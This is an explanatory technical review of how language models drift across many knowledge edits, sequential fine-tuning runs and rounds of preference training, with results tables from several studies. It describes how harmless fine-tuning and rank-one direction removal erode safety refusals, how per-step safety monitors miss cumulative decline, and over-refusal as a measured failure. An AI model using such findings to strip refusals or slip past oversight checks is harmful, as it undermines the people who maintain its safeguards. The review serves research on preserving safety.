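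Directions that REVIVE doesn't protect can still drift. Over 10,000 edits to one layer of GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, the norm of the edited weight matrix rose from 105.5 to 163.5 with REVIVE and to 20,947 without it. The final matrix with REVIVE was therefore at least 58 units from the original, more than half the original norm. Most of this rise came in the first 2,000 edits, but the norm was still growing slowly at the end. If it kept growing long enough, the unprotected part could outweigh the protected part, even with the original directions intact. On the language tasks, Llama-3-8B models edited with REVIVE kept 86% of their performance on average after 10,000 edits, far more than with unfiltered MEMIT, where performance collapsed.

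### Interference between edits

Edits can also damage one another. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, call the accumulated interference "superimposed noise". They write the weight change for a single fact as Δ = αβᵀ, so that its effect on an input k is

Δk = (β·k)α.

The activation vector β determines how strongly an input triggers the edit, and the influence vector α determines what the edit adds to the output. In practice, every edit responds slightly to inputs other than the fact it was meant to change.

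To measure the noise for a fact, Cao and colleagues add up the effects of all the edits on that fact's input, take the squared length of the total, and subtract the squared length of the fact's own edit. The noise depends on how strongly the other edits respond to this input and how much their influence vectors overlap. Suppose that 3,000 other edits each respond at 1% of full strength and all influence vectors have length 1. The intended effect then has length 1, while the interference has length 30 if the other edits' vectors all point the same way and about 0.55 if they are all at right angles to one another.

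In experiments with GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B, the success rate of edits fell as the noise rose, and fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. AlphaEdit reduced unwanted responses well below MEMIT's level but still lost accuracy over a long run, because it did not limit the overlap between influence vectors. DeltaEdit limits that overlap. When past edits already strongly affect the input for a new fact, it keeps the new influence vector at right angles to the main directions of the accumulated changes. After 3,000 edits to GPT2-XL with DeltaEdit, the new answer was the most probable one for 94% of edits, compared with 86% for AlphaEdit and 26% for MEMIT.

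DeltaEdit decides when to apply its constraint by comparing the accumulated effect with a running average of recent values. Cao and colleagues chose this moving threshold because the effect keeps growing, but a threshold that rises with the drift does not cap the noise. Overlap between influence vectors also becomes unavoidable in a long enough sequence of edits, because a layer with 4,096 output dimensions can hold at most 4,096 vectors that are all at right angles to one another. DeltaEdit avoids at most three-quarters of the dimensions, which leaves room for new edits but allows some overlap with old ones.

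### How AlphaEdit can fail despite its projection

If ΔK₀ is exactly zero for every AlphaEdit update, the sum of a million updates also leaves the outputs for K₀ unchanged. But Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's performance on language tasks collapsed completely after 8,000 AlphaEdit edits.

One reason is that the projection protects only the inputs in K₀, a sample of factual statements. The model's general abilities also depend on inputs that the sample does not represent, and changes in how the model responds to those inputs can accumulate unchecked. The projection does not protect the edits either. AlphaEdit's formula takes earlier edits into account, but Cao and colleagues found that it controls only how strongly those edits respond to other inputs.

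The protection of K₀ is also unlikely to be exact. A large, varied sample uses every direction in the input space at least a little, which leaves no direction completely free for edits. A practical projection has to ignore directions that the sample uses only weakly, so each update can slightly change the protected outputs, and these changes can add up. AlphaEdit also edits five consecutive layers of Llama-3-8B, so a small change to the first layer's protected outputs alters the inputs to the other four, whose projections may then no longer match the inputs they should protect.

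### Results after 20,000 and 500,000 edits

Ma and colleagues tested much longer sequences, comparing MEMIT and AlphaEdit with two newer editors, UltraEdit and their own StableEdit, over 20,000 edits in batches of 100. ZsRE is a set of factual questions. FEVER is a set of claims, and each edit makes the model label a claim true or false, chosen at random. The table gives efficacy in per cent.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | Llama-3-8B, FEVER | Mistral-7B, ZsRE |
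|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.76 | 0.02 | 44.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.10 | 6.39 | 0.00 |
| UltraEdit | 90.07 | 95.39 | 85.30 |
| StableEdit | 90.61 | 97.89 | 87.39 |

Llama-3-8B answered more than a third of the ZsRE questions as desired before any editing, and it did far worse after editing with MEMIT. AlphaEdit came close to the newer methods in that test but failed on FEVER and on Mistral-7B. A developer who had tried AlphaEdit only on Llama-3-8B with ZsRE would have had little reason to expect those failures.

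Cao and colleagues' analysis may explain the failure on FEVER. They found that controlling overlap helped less on ZsRE, whose answers differ more from one another, than on a dataset with more similar answers. FEVER has only two possible answers, so thousands of edits probably push the output in nearly the same directions. The failure on Mistral-7B may partly reflect the setup, because Ma and colleagues ran AlphaEdit with its published settings, but for each model and dataset they chose which layers StableEdit would edit.

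The longest comparison on real changes used 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of updates to the Wikidata knowledge base, made in about 5,000 batches. It included only UltraEdit and StableEdit, because most other methods had collapsed or would have taken too long.

| Model | Efficacy: original | UltraEdit | StableEdit | Specificity: original | UltraEdit | StableEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
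| Llama-3-8B | 24.92 | 68.99 | 72.44 | 38.87 | 52.28 | 53.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.14 | 71.78 | 74.54 | 41.62 | 55.40 | 56.49 |
| GPT-J-6B | 29.97 | 66.46 | 71.47 | 32.58 | 47.90 | 52.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.97 | 62.73 | 69.20 | 34.50 | 48.52 | 54.09 |

Both methods lost some efficacy, but neither collapsed. On Llama-3-8B, StableEdit's efficacy was 81.22% after 17,000 edits from the same collection and 72.44% after 500,000. UltraEdit's fell from 79.60% to 68.99%, and on Qwen2.5-7B it dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits. On another dataset, both methods remained stable for 2 million edits.

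### Lifelong normalization

UltraEdit and StableEdit share a technique that Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalization. For each new fact, the editor computes a gradient, a vector that indicates how the matrix's output should change to make the new answer more likely. It keeps a running mean of these gradients and a running measure of their variation. It subtracts the mean from the new gradient, divides by the variation, and computes the weight change from the result, with a penalty on large changes.

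Subtracting the mean matters most for drift. If all edits share a direction, for instance because they all make short factual answers more likely, then without subtraction every update would push the weights in that direction and the pushes would add up. Subtraction leaves mostly the part of each update specific to its fact, and for unrelated facts these parts point in different directions.

The running mean becomes more accurate as edits accumulate, so early edits can help later ones. Ma and colleagues found that the second half of a sequence of edits worked better after the first half than on its own. StableEdit therefore begins with a warm-up of 2,000 edits, or 20,000 for the longest sequences. It also corrects for correlations between the components of the gradient, whereas UltraEdit rescales each component separately. In one test, Ma and colleagues used only 100 warm-up examples to estimate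 the mean and variation, without editing any facts. Scores changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, so the warm-up's benefit comes mainly from better estimates.

They also proved a theorem that splits each update into a part due to error in the estimated mean and a part specific to the new facts. The first part shrinks as the estimate improves, and the second has a bounded expected squared size. For unrelated facts, the expected overlap between two updates tends to zero as the sequence gets longer, so the updates become nearly orthogonal (at right angles).

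The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The facts in every batch come independently from the same distribution.
- Gradients have bounded average size and change smoothly as the weights change.
- The variation in the gradients is neither zero nor unlimited in any direction.
- Some quantities in the update formula do not take extreme values too often.
- The true mean and variation of the gradients shift less and less with each update, at a rate faster than 1/t.

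The proof relies heavily on the last assumption, that shifts in the mean gradient shrink towards zero. Ma and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loop in which small updates keep the gradients steady, which in turn keeps the updates small, but their proof does not establish this loop. They show that the shift in the mean gradient is at most proportional to the size of the update, and the theorem guarantees only that updates stay bounded. This implies that the shifts are bounded too, but not that they shrink towards zero.

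The supporting measurements are weaker than they look. The true mean is unknown, so Ma and colleagues tracked changes in the running mean and found that they soon became small. But when batches are the same size, batch t moves the running mean by only 1/t of the gap between that batch's mean and the previous running mean. After 1,000 batches, even a large gap would barely move it. These changes would therefore become small even if the true mean kept moving within a fixed range.

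Real corrections do not all come from one distribution either. To test an abrupt change, Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits from one dataset and then 400 from ZsRE. StableEdit's efficacy on those 400 was 89.45%, compared with 93.32% without the switch and 79.12% for UltraEdit. StableEdit can evidently tolerate one such change, though 400 edits is a short test.

### Slower growth without a limit

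Even if the updates are orthogonal, drift still grows with the square root of their number. Making 500,000 edits in batches of 100 takes 5,000 updates, which would move the weights about 71 step lengths from the original, compared with 5,000 if the updates were aligned. For 2 million edits, the distance is about 141 step lengths. Lifelong normalization can therefore greatly slow drift, but the distance still increases with every batch, and nothing in the method moves the weights back towards the original.

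Even the figure of 71 is a best case, because a small overlap between updates matters a great deal when there are many of them. Let ρ be the average cosine between two updates, which is 0 for orthogonal updates and 1 for aligned ones. After n updates of length s, the distance is

s·√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

With n = 5,000 and ρ = 0.01, this comes to about 505 step lengths, seven times the distance for perfectly orthogonal updates. Ma and colleagues measured cosines between consecutive updates and found them close to zero, but an average of 0.01 over all pairs would be hard to see in such a plot. The theorem states only that the overlap between unrelated edits tends to zero, which guarantees growth slower than n but not as slow as √n. Related edits, such as several corrections about the same company, may keep overlapping.

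The drift would stay bounded if the updates shrank fast enough. If the updates were orthogonal, it would be enough for the length of update t to be proportional to 1/t, because only the sum of the squared lengths must be finite. Ma and colleagues observed that StableEdit's updates tended to shrink on Llama-3-8B, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### What the scores measure

Specificity scores do not measure how far an edited model has moved from the original. Ma and colleagues define specificity as unchanged behaviour, but they score it by comparing the model's answers with fixed labels. If those labels were the original model's answers, the original would score 100%. On WikiBigEdit, the original Llama-3-8B scored 38.87%, and after 500,000 edits with StableEdit it scored 53.83%. The edited model therefore changed its answers to at least about 15% of the unrelated questions. On FEVER,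 the score rose from 0.26% to 69.24%, so at least about 69% of the answers changed. These changes may be improvements, since the edits may have taught the model to answer in the format the benchmark uses, but the specificity requirement was supposed to prevent them.

Like any accuracy score, specificity also misses changes that cancel out. The share of changed answers, which Usama and Qadir used, would measure drift directly.

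Another common score counts an unrelated question as preserved if the model still gives the original answer a higher probability than the answer the edit was meant to introduce. In Cao and colleagues' tests, MEMIT scored 81.62% on this measure after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, but 0% when the original answer had to be the most probable of all. A model that produces nonsense can pass the first test if it gives one wrong answer an even lower probability than the right one. Zhang and colleagues note that a high score may also mean the edits failed to change anything.

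Comparisons between editors can also make drift look smaller. On similar questions about other subjects, REVIVE raised MEMIT's score from 48.11% to 62.17% after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues correctly report this as a 29% improvement over MEMIT. But the original model scored 89.73%, so the edited model had still lost more than 27 percentage points.

The evidence that lifelong normalization prevents collapse has a related weakness. Ma and colleagues removed the normalization from StableEdit, made 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B and described the result as a dramatic collapse. Efficacy fell from 78.90% with normalization to 39.13% without it, but the original model had scored 39.14%. The other four scores were also within 0.03 percentage points of their original values. A collapsed model would be unlikely to match the original this closely on five measures, so the edits almost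 certainly had no effect.

Updates also shrank to almost nothing without normalization in the tests on GPT-J, which fits the theory but could reflect the learning rate. Ma and colleagues found that the largest variance of the gradients was typically between 0.000001 and 0.0001, so dividing by the standard deviation makes a typical gradient at least 100 times larger. Removing that division without changing the learning rate makes the updates far too small. A fairer test would remove the normalization and then raise the learning rate until the edits worked again. The measured cosines are better evidence for the theory, because they moved well away from zero without normalization. But normalization is clearly not enough by itself, since MEND and MALMEN, two older editors that use it, had efficacies of 0.00% and 3.86% on Llama-3-8B after 20,000 ZsRE edits.

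### Checking against the original during a long run

Performance on general language tasks is a better measure of drift, because researchers can compare the edited model directly with a fixed reference, the original model. Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on five such tasks over the course of 30,000 edits. With StableEdit, the model's scores stayed close to the original's throughout, and with UltraEdit they largely did too. These tasks cover a small part of what a model can do.

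It is hard to decide in advance how often to repeat such tests, because collapse can be sudden. In Zhang and colleagues' MEMIT experiment, the model would have passed a re-audit after 1,000 edits, but the next 1,000 destroyed it. A clean result is therefore a poor guide to how many more edits are safe. For StableEdit, the tests of general ability stop at 30,000 edits. The sequences of 500,000 and 2 million edits have only editing scores, which can rise even as the model moves further from the original.

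## Fine-tuning one model on task after task

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of a new task. A company might fine-tune one chat model for medicine, then for law, then for writing code. Each run changes far more of the model's behaviour than a factual edit does, and it can weaken trained behaviour unrelated to the task. Researchers have studied refusals closely, measuring them by attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

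### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly weakened the refusals of safety-trained chat models, as Bach, Nguyen and colleagues recount in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). As few as ten deliberately harmful examples could also compromise a model.

Qi and colleagues later traced the fragility to the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect and new training can easily change the model's behaviour. Another explanation, proposed by Ji and colleagues, is that pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so further training tends to move a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

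Bach and colleagues tested which fine-tuning examples most weaken a model's safety training. They ranked Dolly's examples by gradient size, meaning how strongly each one would change the weights, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B on sets of 3,000. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% before this training to 5.8% with mid-sized gradients, 12.7% with a random selection and 18.4% with the largest gradients. Training on the largest-gradient examples also left the model closest to its pretrained version in KL divergence and furthest from its safety-trained version, as Ji and colleagues' explanation predicts.

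The large-gradient examples contained no harmful content. Many were classification tasks or short factual questions. Answers in this group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the medium-gradient group. A chat model tends to write at length, so training it to give a one-word answer requires a big change in how it responds.

### What a limit on one run leaves open

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze a weight matrix W₀ and train only a change BA, where B and A are thin matrices, so that the change has a low rank r, such as 16. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can use, but not how large it is. If the developer merges each adapter into the model before the next run, then after n runs

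Wₙ = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ,

and the total change can have rank nr. With r = 16 and a matrix 4,096 wide, 256 runs could alter every direction.

A low-rank change may be enough to remove a model's refusals. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from the internal activations of 13 open models and nearly eliminated their refusals of harmful requests. Removing a direction u from a matrix's output turns W into W − uuᵀW, which is a change of rank one, so even the tightest possible limit on rank permits it.

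Capping the number of steps and the learning rate limits how far the weights can move in one run, but the limit applies to each run separately, so changes can add up across runs. A very tight limit also keeps the model from learning the new task as well. When Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, cut the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning to a tenth, the model forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

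Bach and colleagues tried capping the size of each gradient instead. Over a sequence of four tasks, halving the usual cap lowered average attack success only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while filtering out the large-gradient examples lowered it to 10.2%. Capping a gradient doesn't change its direction, so many capped steps can still add up to a large change.

### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks (completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in every possible order. For each task, they trained a rank-16 adapter on 5,000 examples and merged it into the model before starting the next. After each task, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and used a second model to judge the answers. Before fine-tuning, attack success was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.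 The table shows the percentage after each task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral: 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Llama: 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Questions, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, questions | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, questions, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
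| Summaries, questions, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Questions, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

All twelve sequences ended with attack success above its original level, by 16.6 points on average for Mistral and 27.7 for Llama. But the increase was not steady. Of the 24 second and third stages, 14 raised attack success, eight lowered it and two left it unchanged. Six of the eight decreases came after training on code. Training on question answering raised attack success wherever it came in the sequence.

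The last task therefore strongly affects how vulnerable the model ends up. After the final task, attacks on Llama succeeded an average of 47.7% of the time when that task was question answering, 30.8% when it was summarization and 22.1% when it was code. The tasks ranked in the same order for Mistral. Science questions have short answers, so Bach and colleagues' finding about short targets may explain part of this, but neither team tested the connection.

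A developer could not have predicted these results by fine-tuning the original model on each task separately. Question answering alone raised Llama's attack success by 4.6 points, but it added 21.7 points when it came third, after summaries and code. The three separate increases add up to about 52 points for Llama and 37 for Mistral, which overstates the total increase in every order.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three consecutive runs. Attack success rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, compared with 7.1 and 24.6 after a single run on 5,000 code examples. These results come from one random seed, but they don't suggest that smaller runs are safer.

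### Replaying examples and matching the original's outputs

Replay mixes stored examples into later training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built a fixed buffer of 500 examples and added it to the training data for every task. It held 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests, worded to look harmful, paired with helpful answers. They used the buffer in two ways, separately and together:

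loss = CE(task) + β·CE(buffer answers) + α·MSE(current logits, original logits).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which falls as the model gives the supplied answer a higher probability. MSE is the mean squared difference, and logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Setting β = 1 and α = 0 gives supervised replay, which trains the model on the stored answers. Setting β = 0 and α = 1 gives logit matching, which keeps the model's logits on the buffer close to the original model's. The team computed the original model's logits before the first task and used them as a fixed reference at every stage.

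A model that refused everything would bring attack success to zero, so they also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refuses. The table shows the final results in per cent, averaged over three of the six orders. The over-refusal figures come from the harder of two test sets.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
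|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Task data only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Logit matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

With supervised replay, Mistral finished 51.1 points below the original model on attack success and 53.4 points above it on over-refusal. With logit matching, it finished 5.4 below and 5.1 above. Replay therefore moved Mistral much further from the original than task training did, but in the opposite direction. A developer who wants a safer model may welcome that, but of the two methods, only logit matching limits drift.

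Task training made both models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests. Llama's over-refusal rate fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, which most users would consider an improvement. Logit matching prevented this drop as well as the increase in compliance with harmful requests.

In two task orders on Mistral, when the team used both losses, a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points. Task scores were similar under all the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed differences of more than 60 points in attack success.

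Tracking the model's internals would not have helped much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far the refusal direction had turned, using the cosine between its original and final positions. On Mistral the cosine was 0.74 after task training and 0.72 after supervised replay, yet attack success was 69.6% after task training and 1.0% after replay. With logit matching, the cosine stayed at 0.98. Limiting this rotation would keep the model near the original, but you can't tell from a large rotation whether the model has become more or less safe.

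### A reference that moves with the model

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used both a moving reference, the previous checkpoint, and a fixed one, the original model. They used 500 safety examples to estimate which directions in the adapter weights most affect safe answers, about eight per layer, and removed most of each task's update along those directions. They also penalized the KL divergence between the new model and the previous checkpoint on the same examples. After each task, they compared the model's refusal rate on 200 harmful requests with the original model's. If the rate had fallen by more than 5%, they gave the model a short round of extra safety training.

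The penalty therefore measures change from the previous checkpoint, while the monitor measures change from the original model. Guo and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 5,000 examples per task. Their safety score averages measures of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Training | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
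| 10% safety data in each task | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor did far better than ordinary fine-tuning, but it still lost about two points per task with no sign of levelling off. Each version kept at least 97% of its predecessor's score. All five updates would have passed a gate that allowed a 5% loss at each step, even though the total loss was almost 11%.

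The monitor did not stop this decline. After three tasks the average score was 93.2% of the original model's, below the 95% that Guo and colleagues had set as their tolerance, even though every round of extra training had lifted the monitored score back above the threshold. The monitor checks only refusals, so it can miss losses in truthfulness or fairness. When the parts were compared, the KL penalty added 1.3 points and the monitor 1.5, while removing updates along the protected directions accounted for most of the improvement. Using the original model's outputs on the 500 examples as the penalty's target, instead of the previous checkpoint's, would keep the target fixed across tasks.

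A fixed reference sometimes did worse. Guo and colleagues re-estimated the protected directions after each task and merged them with the old ones, which gave a final score of 85.2, compared with 80.1 when they kept the first set throughout. As the weights change, safe answers come to depend on different directions, so a list made for the original model goes out of date. The behaviour to preserve should stay fixed, but the estimate of which weights produce it needs updating.

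The result for mixed-in safety data is hard to reconcile with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's. Their buffer made up about 9% of each run and pushed attack success below the original level, but in Guo and colleagues' runs the score fell by more than 26 points in three tasks despite 10% safety data. The two teams used different safety examples and scores, so the share of replayed data is evidently a poor predictor of how well replay will work.

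### Selecting the training examples

Bach and colleagues' own method needs no reference model and no safety data. They discard examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, compute the current model's gradient for each remaining example, and train on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They fine-tuned each of three models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

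| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| A random fifth | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty towards the original | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Selected fifth | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Part of the gain comes from training on less data. On LLaMA-3.1, training on a random fifth of the data gave almost half of the improvement. The KL penalty did little even though its reference was fixed, perhaps because it was too weak or covered the wrong inputs.

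Bach and colleagues measure drift from the original model with a score for how much random change to the weights a model's safety can withstand. But nothing in their training pulls the model back to the original, and average attack success over four stages does not show whether it was still rising at the end. Selection probably makes each step less harmful without bounding the cumulative effect.

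Their results also depend heavily on task order. When they moved medical questions ahead of mathematics on LLaMA-3.1, attack success fell from 18.3% to 1.0% with selection and from 43.6% to 11.0% with the KL penalty. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that order had little effect when they tested all six orders of medicine, law and code. Ordinary fine-tuning ended with scores between 40.5 and 44.9, and SafeAnchor with scores between 83.9 and 85.2. Their score combines three kinds of behaviour and is averaged over five random seeds, which would smooth out some differences. A developer cannot assume that either pattern will hold for a new set of tasks, so a safety result for one order is weak evidence about another.

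### Penalties on distance from old weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier behaviour. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its old value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of answers to old examples with respect to that weight. Fᵢ is large when a small change in the weight would greatly alter those answers, so moving that weight adds a large penalty. For small changes, half the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models on the old examples, if interactions between weights are negligible. The approximation gets worse as the weights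 move away from θ*.

Over a sequence, the effect depends on which old weights θ* refers to. Suppose every new task pulls one weight upwards with the same force g, so that the best value is θ* + g/(λF), and g/(λF) is 0.1. If the developer resets θ* to the latest weights after each task, the weight moves by 2 over 20 tasks. If θ* stays at the original value, the weight never ends up more than 0.1 away from it. But as with ENCORE's penalty on edits, a fixed reference would also pull back changes that earlier tasks needed, which is a reason to reset θ*.

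Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared EWC with other methods on Llama-2-7B, which they trained on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned on one further task. Because there was only one further task, the original and the previous checkpoint are the same model, so the experiment can't show which is the better reference. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

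| Training | Mathematics | Film-review sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Logit matching on stored safety examples | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Matching internal states on task data | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

EWC helped least after training on mathematics, and in the code task it cut the share of programming problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. Logit matching preserved refusals much better and reduced task performance by at most 2.8 points. EWC's results over longer sequences were just as uneven. In Bach and colleagues' tests, it halved attack success on Qwen2.5 but lowered it only from 44.2% to 40.2% on LLaMA-3.1. In Guo and colleagues' three-task sequence, EWC raised the final safety score from 43.6 to 52.1, still far below the original model's 91.4.

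Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested another weight-based method, Safe LoRA, which projects updates onto directions derived from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. These directions stay fixed throughout the sequence of tasks. Safe LoRA lowered attack success on Llama from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, attack success was slightly higher with the same Safe LoRA setting than without Safe LoRA.

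### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on supplied answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), which has the model produce its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. At equal performance on the new task, RL caused much less forgetting.

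To find what predicts forgetting, one study trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise items of clothing, then continued training on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the base model to the new one, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 80% for total variation distance and 58% for the change in weights scaled by Fisher information, which is the quantity that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises. In language models, the same kind of curve in KL divergence explained 71%.

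Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its base version. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which suggests that what the model learns matters more than the algorithm. RL usually keeps the model close to its base version because it reinforces answers the model already gives fairly often. They prove that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the model at the start of training.

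When a model is fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks, each run starts from the previous run's checkpoint. RL keeps each step small but does nothing to return the model to the original.

Other evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues, working at the same time, also found that RL forgets less, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across their models and tasks was only 0.52. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks in one case at a divergence of 3.0, but 6.2 points in another at a divergence of 47.8. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which adds noise. Removing the explicit KL penalty from RL made little difference in most of their tests, so they attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers. Supervised training brought much of the same benefit when the model regenerated the answers at each pass through the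 data.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that RL methods forget when they train models that process images and text on a series of tasks. It attributes this to the usual penalty, which limits KL divergence on the current task, whereas the divergence on earlier tasks' inputs is what bounds the loss on those tasks. Its remedy estimates the divergence on earlier tasks' inputs from Fisher information, much as EWC does. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link between KL divergence and forgetting in a proof, so it does not test that link.

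The results support using KL divergence as a warning sign within one run, but not yet as a cumulative budget across tasks, because each new task measures it on different inputs. A divergence of 2 nats on medical questions and one of 2 nats on code describe different parts of the model's behaviour, and neither measures change on the tasks it learned earlier.

### Faults in the reference and inputs it misses

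Even perfectly matching the original model reproduces its faults. After logit matching, Mistral still fulfilled 46.7% of harmful requests because the original fulfilled 52.1%, and Llama refused 74.9% of difficult harmless requests. Developers therefore need to correct such faults before they store the reference model, or add training examples that deliberately teach the new model to behave differently from it.

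A reference also constrains the model only on the inputs where developers apply it. With both replay and logit matching, attacks on Llama succeeded an average of 1.1% of the time on HarmBench across six task orders, well below the original model's 5.8%. On another set of harmful requests, the average was 4.7%, slightly above the original's 4.1%. Over-refusal stayed at the original level on the harder test set but rose from 4.8% to 10.4% on the easier one. All the harmful requests were direct, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test attacks that adapt to the model's defences. Any test that developers run before an update can likewise detect drift only on the inputs it includes.

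Protection sometimes extends beyond the chosen inputs, but not reliably. Alssum and colleagues tested matching the safety-trained model's internal states on the new task's data, without stored safety examples. After training on harmless mathematics, the attack success rate was 2.7%, compared with 66.0% without matching. It stayed at 2.7% when harmful requests with harmful answers made up a tenth of the data, but rose to 55.6% when they made up a fifth. At that higher share, matching logits on stored safety examples kept the rate to 3.5%.

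## Repeated rounds of preference training

Developers use preference training for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, where some answers are better than others but no program can check which. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers repeat the process in rounds. Most methods penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, and the total drift depends heavily on whether that reference stays the same from round to round.

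### The reward model and the penalty

A reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers usually train it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%.

The score is a proxy for what people want. A model trained only to raise it can find answers that the reward model overrates, so developers add a penalty. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, π, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The usual objective, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is to maximise

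E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

E_π[r(y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers y, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind in the reward model's training data.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

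where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

With β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to any other answer by e, or about 2.7. The exact solution therefore changes the relative probability of two answers only if their rewards differ. But real training only approximates this solution, and all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so behaviour that doesn't affect the reward can also change.

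### Limits relative to the last version

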